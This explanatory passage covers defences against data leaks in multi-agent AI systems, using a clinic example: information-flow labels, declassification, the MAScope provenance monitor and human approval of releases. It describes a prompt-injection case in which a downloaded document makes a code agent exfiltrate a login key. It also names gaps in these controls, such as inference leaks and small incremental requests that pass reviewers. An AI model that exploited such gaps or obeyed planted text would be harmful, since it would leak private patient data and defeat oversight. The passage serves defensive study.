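Garby and colleagues also report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, whose tracking relies on a machine-checked proof, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without the checks.

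FIDES tracks data that an agent copies, but deliberately doesn't track what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the clinic's agent books an infusion room only for cancer patients, anyone who can see the booking learns the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every visible action after an agent had read private data. Garby and colleagues object that such deliberate exceptions are hard to audit, because a reviewer can't easily tell an intended exception from a leak.

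CaMeL's rules also apply to one tool call at a time. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they cannot directly express conditions on a whole run. A rule might therefore allow each of several appointments and charges to be disclosed, even though together they reveal that someone is having chemotherapy.

These systems do little to hide the developer's instructions, which FIDES treats as public. Labelling a prompt as secret wouldn't help much, because every answer the agent wrote under that prompt would inherit the label, and the software would have to block them all.

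Labels also tend to become stricter as data spreads, a problem called label creep. If the clinic's shared memory contained one note that only the doctor may read, only the doctor could read any answer based on the whole memory. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this in a simulator. Features of the connections between agents correlated closely with the loss of usefulness, with rank correlations of up to 0.96. The number of agents and the way tools were divided among them also mattered. Good design reduced the loss but couldn't prevent it.

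A working system therefore needs controlled exceptions that lower a label, which security engineers call declassification. The clinic could have software convert a surgeon's letter into a number of minutes and mark only that number as readable by the scheduling agent. Schemas are also useful here, because their narrow fields are the safest things to exempt. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points to a related approach that measures how much information a release reveals, instead of treating every release as either a leak or safe.

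### Recording where data came from

Some leaks will get past all these controls, so the clinic needs to be able to trace them. A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and which agents and files it passed through.

*Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, a poster by Wei, Shen and colleagues for the NDSS security symposium, describes a monitor called MAScope. It combines the agents' messages and tool calls with operating system records, such as files opened and network connections made, into a log. Each entry records who did what to which object, and when. MAScope links the entries into a graph and checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data has gone somewhere unauthorised, and whether each agent has kept to its role.

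In the team's example, a web agent downloads a document, and a code agent uses it to update a script. The document causes the code agent to add lines that send a private login key to an outside server, and a third agent then runs the script. Each agent's action looks normal by itself, and no message between the agents needs to contain the key. The operating system's records show the script reading the key and sending it out, and the graph connects this to the downloaded document.

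MAScope raises alerts, so the data may already have leaked by the time someone reads one. Wei and colleagues present a single case study and leave detection rates and running costs to future work. For now, provenance records are best seen as a way to investigate leaks from planted text or a compromised agent. They can also reveal over-sharing. But a log of every private item's path is itself sensitive, so the clinic should record references to the data instead of copies.

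### Asking a person before data leaves

Some requests need a person's judgment. An insurer may have a good reason to ask for a surgeon's letter, and always refusing would delay the patient's claim. The clinic can require a staff member to approve such releases.

Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval lead to confirmation fatigue, and Tallam and Miller suggest reserving them for riskier actions. In their scheme, an agent can read public or openly shared internal data after a basic check. Changes within the user's environment need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data, and anything irreversible or visible to outsiders needs stronger approval. Tallam and Miller don't report testing this scheme with CaMeL.

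Having a person check every outgoing message would still take the clinic too much time. If it sends 300 messages a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, a member of staff would spend 100 minutes a day approving them. Software could release messages that match a schema and go to a permitted reader, such as appointment confirmations, and send only the exceptions to a reviewer. With 20 exceptions a day, the reviewer could spend a few minutes on each difficult one.

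The request should show the exact data, the recipient and the sources that influenced the release. Ordinary software should generate this request from the provenance record, because a misled agent might describe the release as routine. For the surgeon's letter, the reviewer would see that the request began with a message from the insurer and that the claim form has no field for a letter.

Human approval can stop planted text, a compromised agent or an outside user from getting private data out in one obvious release. It works less well against an attacker who asks for a little at a time, since each request may look reasonable. It does nothing to stop the clinic's own agents from over-sharing with each other, because no data leaves the system and nobody is asked to approve it.
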